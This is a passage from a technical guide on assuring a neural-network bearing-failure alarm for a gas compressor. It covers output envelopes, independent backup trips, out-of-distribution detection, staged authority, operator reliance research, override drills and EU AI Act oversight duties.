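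If the plant kept only hourly summaries, the engineers have no individual readings to count or thin. They can still ask the technicians how they logged suspect machines, then log a healthy compressor at the high rate for three weeks. At the usual false-alarm rate of 1%, those roughly 500 hours should produce about five false alarms. If the network raises 30, the extra readings are the likely cause, provided the load, oil and weather stayed much the same.

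## Limiting what the model can do in operation

The compressor's engineers still can't explain why the network recommends a shutdown, and their tests suggest that part of its score came from the technicians' logging habits. But they can limit the damage from a wrong output. A short program between the network and the compressor can block dangerous commands, and a separate trip can stop the machine if the network misses a failing bearing. Engineers write both from requirements, so they can verify them conventionally.

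### Where the safety argument rests

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that neither testing nor studying the design can provide enough assurance for a neural network in a critical system. They conclude that engineers should trust the network as little as possible, surround it with simpler components and base the safety argument on those components. They call this the dependability perspective and note that engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

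On the opposing view, called the trustworthiness perspective, developers make the model itself safe enough through careful training, testing and analysis. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, extending the AMLAS guidance to models that learn by trial and error. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and limit collisions with an obstacle. Developers can build penalties for violations into the training, and an independent team then checks the trained model against the requirements. An engineer following the dependability perspective would add a conventional program that stops the wheels when the obstacle sensor detects something too close, whatever the model has learned.

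Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit and that real systems fall between them. The perspectives differ on how much an assurance case may rely on the model itself behaving well. They argue from engineering principles and past practice and do not compare accident rates, so their report cannot show how safe each approach makes a system.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers who can't meet all its objectives for explainability and learning assurance to decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that disables the AI function and hands over to a traditional backup. The more authority the model has and the more critical its function, the more likely they are to need one. This layer can make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. Without that assessment, nobody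 would know which failures the backup has to handle.

### An envelope of permitted outputs

An output envelope is a range of commands that engineers have found safe, together with a program that blocks all others. Suppose the network can adjust the compressor's load. The program might accept loads between 70% and 100% and changes of up to 5 percentage points a minute, and reject any command to start the machine or disable a trip. If the network outputs a command for 40%, the compressor runs at 70%.

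To set these limits, engineers must understand the compressor. In many designs, for example, too little flow lets the gas surge backwards and damage the machine, so a low load can be unsafe. The only things they need to know about the network are which commands it can send and that it cannot bypass the program, so they can set the limits without knowing why it requested 40%.

The method is strongest when a program can check the whole output. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a plan or design is acceptable if it passes a check by a reliable analysis tool, however the AI system produced it. EASA reasons similarly that AI tools used by aviation organizations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tools' outputs. The plant's staff can't check a bearing prediction this way, because they learn the right answer only when the bearing fails or a technician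 opens it.

An envelope also does not protect against missed failures. If a bearing is wearing out and the network recommends normal running, that recommendation is inside any envelope that lets the compressor run.

The checking program needs its own reliable information, which is hard to get in a road vehicle. A program can calculate whether a planned path leaves enough room for a pedestrian, but it usually depends on a neural network to locate the pedestrian. In a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified program that checked the car's plans against the same data would have lacked a correct prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore reserve strong assurance for checking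 programs that use no machine learning, even to perceive their surroundings. Engineers can sometimes make such a program possible by changing the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track.

### A conventional controller that takes over

When blocking a command isn't enough, a conventional controller can take over. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system steers it back if necessary.

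The takeover has to begin early enough. Suppose the aircraft flies at up to 20 metres per second, the backup needs one second to take control, and the aircraft can turn within a radius of 50 metres. If it is heading straight for the boundary in still air, the backup must act at least

20 × 1 + 50 = 70 metres

before the boundary. Engineers need to know the worst state in which the network could leave the aircraft, including its speed and direction. They don't need to know how the network chooses a route.

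The compressor's backup is the written rule that trips the machine if vibration stays above 7 millimetres per second for ten seconds. Engineers must show that a bearing at that level will survive the ten seconds and the time the shaft takes to stop. They must also give the trip its own sensor, processor and power supply, separate from the network's, because one broken sensor could otherwise disable both. EASA's guidance allows for such independence requirements.

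### When the network and the trip miss the same failures

Suppose the trip misses 5% of bearing failures and the network also misses 5%, taking its original test score at face value. The compressor stops if either detects the failure. If the misses are independent, the proportion that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If both instead miss the same 2% of failures, the combined miss rate is 2%, so 200 out of 10,000 failures would go undetected rather than 25.

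The two can miss the same failures without any shared component, because some failures are harder to detect than others. Suppose 90% of failures cause strong vibration, and the trip and the network each miss 1% of these. The other 10% cause little vibration, and each misses 41% of them. Both still miss 5% overall:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05.

Even if their misses are independent within each group, the combined miss rate is

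0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers have no feasible way to validate independence, and no strong reason to believe in it, because some situations are hard for every system. Engineers can still gain modest confidence in it and look for signs that it is absent.

Even modest confidence is hard to get with an unexplained model. An engineer can tell from the trip's rule that it will miss a bearing that loses its oil and seizes before ten seconds of high vibration have passed. Nobody can identify the network's weaknesses this way. Feature attribution gave most of the credit for the network's output to vibration, which suggests that the network may miss the same failures. The training labels could also cause the two to miss the same failures. If the plant mostly recorded a bearing failure when the vibration trip had fired, the network learned to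 imitate the trip.

The plant's records can't show which combined rate is right. If its 200 failure hours came from 20 separate failures, the chance of seeing no joint miss would be about 95% at a combined rate of 0.25% and 67% at a rate of 2%, so finding none would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

Without better evidence, engineers can claim in the assurance case only that the combined miss rate is at most 5%, since the network might miss every failure that the trip misses. They could improve on this by adding a backup that detects wear in another way, such as a sensor for metal particles in the oil. They could also run bearings to failure on a test rig under conditions that produce little vibration.

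Multiplying the probabilities is safer when the backup may have no relevant faults. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that the aircraft's boundary monitor has no such fault, and the network heads out of the permitted airspace on 5% of flights. The chance that the aircraft leaves the airspace on a given flight is then at most 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. These figures can be multiplied because whether the monitor contains a fault doesn't depend on how difficult the flight is. The same calculation doesn't work for the vibration trip, because the engineers already know that it misses failures.

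### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can also check the network's inputs and start the fallback when they look unlike the training data. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. A simple detector measures how far a set of readings lies from the training average, allowing for how the readings usually vary together. For two readings *a* and *b*, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation *r*, the squared distance is

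D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose two vibration sensors on the same bearing have a correlation of 0.9. If both read 2 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is about 4. If one reads 2 above and the other 2 below, D² is 80, although neither reading is unusual by itself. For normally distributed readings, a threshold of 9.2 would flag 1% of ordinary hours. It would pass the first pair and flag the second, in which one sensor is probably faulty.

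Engineers can build this detector from the training data without knowing how the network works. As a result, the detector may flag an unusual reading in a channel that the network does not use, or pass a small change in a channel to which the network is very sensitive. Other detectors use the network's own confidence or internal activations, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

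*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show which errors an out-of-distribution detector could find. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may have failed to learn a third sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A detector that compares inputs with the training data could flag the first two signs. The comparison gives no grounds for flagging the third if the training data contain many examples of it.

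The compressor network has this last kind of fault. When engineers thinned the readings in 150 failure hours to the normal logging rate, the network missed 40 of those hours. If vibration in those 40 hours was only slightly raised, the detector would not flag them as unusual, because the plant's records contain almost 200,000 hours at the normal rate, many with similar readings.

Faulty data can look familiar too. Hodge and colleagues mention software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the network expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit, a bearing at 80°C would arrive as 176, which a range check would catch. But a cold bearing at 25°C would arrive as 77, an ordinary running temperature, so the check would miss it.

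Detectors work best on inputs that are very different from the training data. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a public benchmark that compares detectors on image classifiers, the best methods for a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs had an AUC of roughly 0.95 on obviously different images, such as close-ups of textures. On new categories that resembled familiar ones, the AUC was nearer 0.8. An AUC of 0.8 means that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar image as more unusual than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one one-fifth of the time. These scores also depend on which unfamiliar images the testers chose, and a plant can't collect examples of every unfamiliar input its model might receive.

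Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 1% of the compressor's hours are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 hours it flags 80 unfamiliar hours and 495 familiar ones, so about 14% of its flags are correct.

Failing bearings are rare, so the detector may flag them as unfamiliar. If the plant ignored the network during flagged hours, it could discard a correct alarm. A better rule is to keep the alarm, tell the operator that the readings are unusual, and rely on the vibration trip until someone has inspected the machine.

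### Widening the network's authority in stages

The plant can start by giving the network very little authority and increase it as evidence accumulates. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft third issue of EASA's guidance allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. Early aviation applications are modest. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first might warn pilots that they risk running off the end of the runway.

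For the compressor, the stages might be as follows.

| Stage | What the network may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Record recommendations that operators don't see | False alarms at the normal logging rate are rare enough |
| Advice | Recommend a shutdown to the operator | Inspections confirm wear after most alarms |
| Limited action | Reduce the load to no less than 70% | Few blocked commands and no harm from load changes |
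| Automatic shutdown | Stop the machine unless the operator cancels | No further stage planned |

The engineers should set the figures for each step before they see the results. EASA similarly asks developers, in its guidance, to define target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The engineers don't need an explanation of the network's reasoning, but they must know that the version they tested is the one in use and that conditions haven't changed.

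Three months of continuous running, or about 2,200 hours, would produce some 22 false alarms at the network's present rate but only about two failure hours. The plant could therefore soon learn how many needless shutdowns the network would cause, but it would take years to learn whether the network could safely replace the vibration trip. For that reason, the network should have no authority to cancel a trip at any stage.

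Automatic action also makes the model's predictions harder to check. If the network stops the compressor, nobody can see whether the bearing would have failed. Technicians need to open the bearing after each automatic shutdown, or the plant will count every false alarm as a prevented failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a record of safe operation can support wider use. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Without that confidence, the chance of another *n* hours without a failure is only about even. The plant can use the tenfold rule for the envelope program, because engineers can examine its design, but not for the network. Even where the rule applies, early users accept more risk than later ones.

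Less serious events can give earlier warning. A self-driving car might have a rule to stay one metre away from pedestrians, and repeated violations would show a problem before anyone was hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby call such measures safety performance indicators. The compressor's engineers could count how often the envelope program blocks a command, and how often the vibration trip acts before the network raises an alarm.

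### Needless trips and missing safe states

At its current false-alarm rate of 1%, the network would stop a healthy compressor about 88 times a year. If each restart takes six hours, the plant loses 22 days of production. The plant could stop the compressor only when both the network and the vibration trip signal a fault, but then the compressor would keep running if either one missed a failure.

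| Rule for stopping | Failures missed if misses are independent | Failures missed if 2% defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Either can stop the machine | 0.25% | 2% |
| Both must agree | 9.75% | 8% |

Nuclear power stations reduce this conflict with three layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if that intervention fails. Only the shutdown system has to provide guaranteed protection. The limitation system is still useful because it can prevent emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

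The compressor network would fit well in the middle layer. If each false alarm reduced the load to 70% for an hour, the plant would lose the equivalent of about 26 hours of full production a year instead of 22 days. The vibration trip could still stop the machine by itself, and the network would be used to make such stops less frequent.

Layers can also interfere with each other. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system recognizes a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid this, the main system must predict what will set off the emergency system and sometimes choose a slower or less direct manoeuvre. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in heavy traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control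 on motorways. Engineers would also have to verify the component that chooses between the backups.

All of this assumes that the backup can take a safe action. Stopping a compressor is usually safe, but braking protects a car mainly against what is in front of it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A stationary robotaxi can also block an ambulance. Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle uses energy at the same rate whether or not it moves, so frequent stops could prevent it from finishing its mission, and a long stop in an unsafe zone would violate another requirement.

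A model that reads medical scans may have no safe default. Flagging every doubtful scan leads to unnecessary biopsies, while clearing them leaves some cancers untreated. The usual fallback is to send the scan to a radiologist, which protects the patient only if the radiologist has time to examine it and can still judge it without the model. The compressor's operator would be in a similar position if the compressor supplied gas to a power station in midwinter and there was no spare.

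## Preparing operators to rely on the model or overrule it

Once the network moves from shadow running to advising the operator, the operator has to decide which of its alarms to act on. In 1,000 operating hours, the network raises about 0.95 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

Suppose the plant adds explanations to the alarm screen. They help operators reject 80% of the false alarms, but operators also reject 10% of the true ones. Per 1,000 hours, operators then accept 0.855 true alarms and 2 false ones, so 30% of the alarms they accept are true, but the share of failure hours detected falls from 95% to 85.5%.

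The plant misses one extra failure hour for every 84 needless shutdowns it avoids. At six hours per restart, 84 shutdowns would lose the plant about 500 hours of production, or three weeks. A missed failure that wrecks the compressor could easily lose it more, unless the vibration trip catches most of the failures that operators dismiss.

| Operator's policy | Failure hours detected | Accepted alarms that are real | Right decisions about alarms |
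|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every alarm | 95% | 9% | 9% |
| Use the explanations | 85.5% | 30% | 81% |
| Reject every alarm | 0% | None accepted | 91% |

An operator who rejects every alarm makes the most correct decisions but never detects a failure. The plant therefore can't judge its operators or its explanations by a single accuracy figure.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibrated trust

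*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish both from trust. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behavior an observer can record. An operator may distrust the model and still follow it because the shift supervisor expects them to.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how well the system performs. An alarm from the compressor's network deserves little trust by itself, since eleven in twelve alarms are false. Silence deserves more trust, because a failure follows only about one silent hour in 20,000. Operators can still over-rely on silence, for example by ignoring a grinding noise because no alarm has sounded.

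Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The correlation does not show whether people trusted the right outputs. An operator who came to trust every alarm more would shut down a healthy compressor more often.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that users will notice a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations have this effect with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it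 was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

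Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have done nothing, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss. In either case clinicians remained well below their unaided accuracy. If these effects held in a hospital, a model with explanations would do more harm than good once its biased predictions affected more than about a third of patients:

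4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) ≈ 33%.

Malcom and Smith report that the heat maps did give a clue by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the map marked bone, connect thin bones with age, conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia, and then make the diagnosis without the model's help. The last step was as hard as it would have been with no model. The experiment used written cases and one kind of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that another kind would work better at the bedside.

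### A transparent model and three bathrooms

People might notice errors more easily if they could see the model's whole calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model, a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Only some participants could see the weights. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

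In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights followed theirs. All groups would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

The experiment also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the estimate less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US median.

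This did not happen in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. The researchers suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message saying that the combination was unusual. Among participants who did not get the message, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who did not see them. This difference disappeared among participants who got the message, and they corrected the estimate more.

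A bearing specialist knows compressors far better than most of these participants knew apartments, so the size of the effect may differ for the specialist. The remedy is still easy enough to try. The plant already has a detector for unfamiliar readings, and its warning should appear above the explanation instead of on another screen.

### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly found that explanations help only slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of many experiments and found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

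*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The second gain amounts to one more correct scan for every five surgeons and was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

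In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance, but much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which can happen when gains and losses cancel out. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so another team should repeat it before anyone treats the result as settled. It is still a good reason not to add a language model's explanation to every compressor alarm.

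*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong, and they performed substantially worse when given wrong ones. An operator could likewise know that most alarms are false but be unable to tell whether a particular one is real.

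*Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), a review by Raees and Papangelis, covers 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly. The interventions tested, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices. The review also criticizes the field for largely overlooking realistic decisions.

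Evidence from factories is thinner still. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared two alarm displays for an automotive press line. One gave only warnings and error codes, while the other added causes, confidence and recommended actions. Operators had steadier trust and better awareness of the situation with the fuller display. However, only three operators took part, and they dealt with the same four faults on both displays, so practice could explain part of the difference. Apak presents the results as exploratory and did not test them statistically.

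### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

The more successful explanations gave people something they could check for themselves. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, who showed non-experts a model's predictions about people. One group saw which inputs had mattered most, and another saw similar past cases. Only the past cases improved overall performance. A person can compare a new case with an old one directly, but someone given a list of important inputs must still work out whether the model used them sensibly.

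The message about the unusual apartment worked similarly, because anyone could check it by counting the bedrooms and bathrooms. Neither experiment varied only the effort needed to check, so this explanation of their results is an inference. The explanation also fits the heat maps' failure, because a clinician who doubted the model still had to make the whole diagnosis.

On the compressor, a useful explanation would shorten a physical check. Suppose a technician can take readings with a handheld vibration meter at eight places, and each reading takes four minutes. Checking all eight would take 32 minutes, but the operator has only five. If the explanation identifies one bearing, the technician can check it in time.

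Suppose the meter confirms 95% of true alarms and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. The operator then accepts about 0.90 true alarms and 1 false one per 1,000 hours. About 47% of accepted alarms are real, and detection is 90%. Both figures are higher than for operators who only read explanations and judged whether they sounded right.

The check fails if the explanation points to the wrong bearing, because the technician will find nothing and the operator will reject a true alarm. The plant should therefore rely on the check only if the attribution method has passed its fidelity tests. The check will also confirm fewer true alarms than its general record suggests if the meter and the network tend to miss the same kinds of wear.

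*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, distinguishes two ways designers can reduce over-reliance. They can encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, or help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The handheld reading does the first, and an on-screen note that eleven in twelve alarms are false does the second. The plant can easily provide both.

### What plant operators asked for

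The most detailed guidance for plants like this one is the EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025). The project ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, including the equipment maker ABB, a power company, a mining company and a pulp producer. Its teams observed and interviewed plant staff, built prototypes and revised them after user trials.

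Operators at a coal-fired power station wanted the AI to raise alerts and leave all action to them. They preferred to open its dashboard when they needed it rather than keep it always in view. They rated feature attribution most helpful because it could direct a field operator to the source of a fault. They also valued comparing a sensor's actual trend with its normal one, which their existing systems didn't offer. Examples of similar past events were useful to them too, especially with logbook entries showing what had solved the problem.

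These preferences are consistent with the weak results for feature attribution in experiments, because the power station's operators wanted it for locating a fault, while most experiments tested whether it helped people decide if a prediction was right. The compressor's operator has to do both, and an explanation that is good for locating a fault may be poor for judging a prediction.

Operators in other plants had trouble with some displays. At a mine's flotation plant, which separates minerals with froth, users differed in how well they understood a band showing a forecast's uncertainty. Some were confused when the screen drew past trends over current ones. More generally, operators thought in terms of cause and effect, but attribution scores often reflected correlations.

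The EXPLAIN Project also found that operators often don't distinguish the model from its explanation, although designers do. Suppose the network correctly detects wear in bearing 3, but the attribution method points to bearing 5. A technician inspects bearing 5, finds it healthy and records a false alarm. The plant's records now contain a wrong label, and the operators have lost trust in a network that was right.

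Operators can also come to trust the network more for the wrong reason. If an explanation looks sensible, they may think the network has learned how bearings behave when it was using the logging rate. The training should include one correct alarm with a wrong explanation and one false alarm with a convincing explanation.

The guidebook's evidence is mostly what users said about prototypes, so it can't show how many errors each display prevented. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by the programme behind the project, reports that one partner now sells the vibration-monitoring tool and another uses the visual inspection tool internally.

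### How feedback reached the model

The EXPLAIN partners let users correct the models as well as read their explanations. Vibration analysts could clear an alert on their screen, and inspection staff could label images. Other methods let users tag false alarms so that a filter would suppress similar ones. Users could also mark the parts of a signal that the model should not have used, so that retraining would reduce its reliance on them. Retraining a complex model could take hours or days, so users did not see the effect of a correction straight away.

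Filters of this kind are risky for the compressor. At the rates given earlier, about one in 85 alarms that operators reject is real. If the filter learns from the rejection of a real alarm, it may suppress the next alarm from the same failing bearing. The plant should record a rejection as the operator's opinion and use it as a training label only after an inspection.

The guidebook warns that operators label similar situations differently. It recommends giving more weight to experienced users' feedback, having experts review feedback, and showing people what their corrections changed. The compressor's feedback form should also have separate questions about whether the bearing was worn and whether the explanation pointed to the right bearing.

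### Training on known failures

According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people can judge better when someone points out a few relevant features and shows how to use them. The paper suggests that an AI system's explanations may help people learn in the same way, especially when people and the system are good at different kinds of cases. For the compressor, trainers can go through past failures with the operators and point out which readings gave a warning and which failures the network missed.

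The plant can train operators on stored sensor readings. Operators see a past hour as it would have appeared on the screen, decide what to do within five minutes, and then learn what condition the bearing was in. The cases should include cold starts, false alarms after maintenance, and failures that the network misses at the normal logging rate. Trainers should also tell operators that, at that rate, the network detects only about 76% of failure hours and about one alarm in fourteen would be real.

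Training operators on equal numbers of true and false alarms is efficient, but it teaches them to expect half of all alarms to be real. The last session should therefore use a realistic mix, even though operators will spend most of it on false alarms.

### Shadow running with the operators

Operators can start preparing during shadow running, before they start seeing the network's recommendations while they work. Each time a reading worries them, they write down whether they would stop the compressor and why. At the end of the shift, they compare their notes with what the network recommended.

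Failures will be rare in this period, so operators will mostly learn what false alarms look like. They may find, for instance, that many follow a change of load. The plant can also use their notes to see how well they judged the machine before they had the network's help.

Once the alarm is in use, operators could still make their own judgement before seeing the network's, as participants did in the third apartment experiment. This makes them look at the readings, but people who have committed to an answer may stick to it even when the network is right. Campagner et al. (2026) identified this tendency, which they call self-anchoring, alongside over-reliance in four medical studies with 330 clinicians. The plant should test this practice before requiring it.

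### Override drills

An operator may recognize wrong advice and still hesitate to overrule it. Simulator drills let operators practise both rejecting an alarm and stopping the compressor when the network recommends normal running. Some drills should include a convincing but wrong explanation. In others, the network should stop updating while its last reassuring output remains on the screen.

The drill should cover everything the operator would have to do in the plant, including calling the technician and telling the gas customer that supply will stop. It should also include getting any approval needed for a shutdown, because a five-minute warning is too short if the manager takes ten minutes to answer. Regular drills can slow the loss of skill that comes with long use of automation. Supervisors need to decide in advance how they will treat an operator who stops a healthy machine for good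 reasons. If they punish that operator but never one who makes a mistake by following the network, operators will learn to follow the network.

### Measuring acceptance of right and wrong advice

For each display, the plant needs to know what share of true alarms and what share of false alarms operators accept. Suppose operators accept 95% of true alarms and 60% of false ones when they see only the sensor readings, but 90% and 20% when they also see explanations.

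Both figures fell, so the explanations might simply have made operators more suspicious of every alarm. A measure from signal detection theory separates greater suspicion from a better ability to tell true alarms from false ones:

d′ = z(true alarms accepted) − z(false alarms accepted).

z(p) is the value that a share *p* of a standard normal distribution falls below. Without explanations, d′ is 1.64 − 0.25, or 1.39. With explanations, it is 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12, so operators have become better at telling true alarms from false ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they might have accepted 80% of true alarms and 29% of false ones, and d′ would still be 1.39.

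The comparison also gives a fairer estimate of how much the explanations reduced detection. Operators who saw only the readings rejected 5% of true alarms, which put detection at about 90%. With explanations, detection fell to 85.5%, a loss of about 5 points instead of the 10 in the first calculation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) presents the advice in stages, so that researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. The plant can do the same on the simulator by recording an operator's decision after the readings, again after the alarm and again after the explanation. Some operators should see the alarm and explanation together, because answering three times may itself change how people decide.

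The plant needs about 430 decisions on true alarms with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% in the share of true alarms that operators accept. One compressor produces about eight true alarms a year, so collecting these decisions in live use would take about a century. On the simulator, ten operators could each judge 43 true alarms with each display, mixed with false ones. The plant would need somewhat more decisions than this, because decisions by the same operator tend to be similar.

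People may behave differently when no real machine is at risk, so the plant should also keep measuring how operators respond to alarms during operation. Technicians usually inspect a bearing after an operator accepts an alarm, but they also need to inspect after a random sample of rejections. Otherwise the plant will not know how many true alarms its operators dismissed.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

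The EU's AI Act makes some of this preparation a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The compressor alarm could be one of them, because the Act's list includes safety components in the supply of gas. An alarm that only helped to schedule maintenance might not be on the list.

Article 13, on transparency, requires providers, the firms that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that deployers, the organizations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks, and describe any features that help to explain an output, where this applies. The article therefore doesn't require an explanation for every alarm. A clear statement of how many alarms are false, and of how badly the network performs at the normal logging rate, might help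 the compressor's operators interpret alarms correctly more than a chart of attribution scores would.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, detect malfunctions, and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

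The EXPLAIN guidebook quotes both articles from a 2023 European Parliament page that predates the Act's adoption, and its wording has "users" where the final text has "deployers". Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which would include the compressor alarm, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as lifts.

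Neither article sets limits on over-reliance or under-reliance. A plant could train its operators, warn them about automation bias and install a stop button without knowing how many true alarms they reject. The plant's safety engineer will have to set these limits, based on the cost of a missed failure and the number of failures that the vibration trip can be shown to catch.

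## Finding the cause of a failure

The compressor's trip code should stop the machine after ten seconds of vibration above 7 millimetres per second. Suppose it lets the machine run for a minute at 9 millimetres per second. An engineer replays the recorded readings through the code and finds that a timer restarts whenever a reading is missing. She corrects that line, replays the recording and confirms that the trip now acts after ten seconds. She can also see which other functions use the timer, so she knows what else to test.

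The same method fails on the network, because the error isn't in any single parameter. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, warns that a lack of explainability hinders the diagnosis of failures. An investigator can usually hope to find only a condition in the inputs, training records or surrounding equipment that triggers the failure and whose removal stops it.

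### The order of work

1. Make the system safe.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone restarts, retrains or repairs anything.
3. Reproduce the failure.
4. Rule out the sensors, the ordinary software and the data pipeline (the equipment and programs that carry readings to the model).
5. Find out whether the failure is isolated or systematic.
6. Form a hypothesis about the model.
7. Test it by changing the suspected cause and nothing else.
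8. Choose a repair and carry it out.
9. Look for new faults, including any that the repair introduced.

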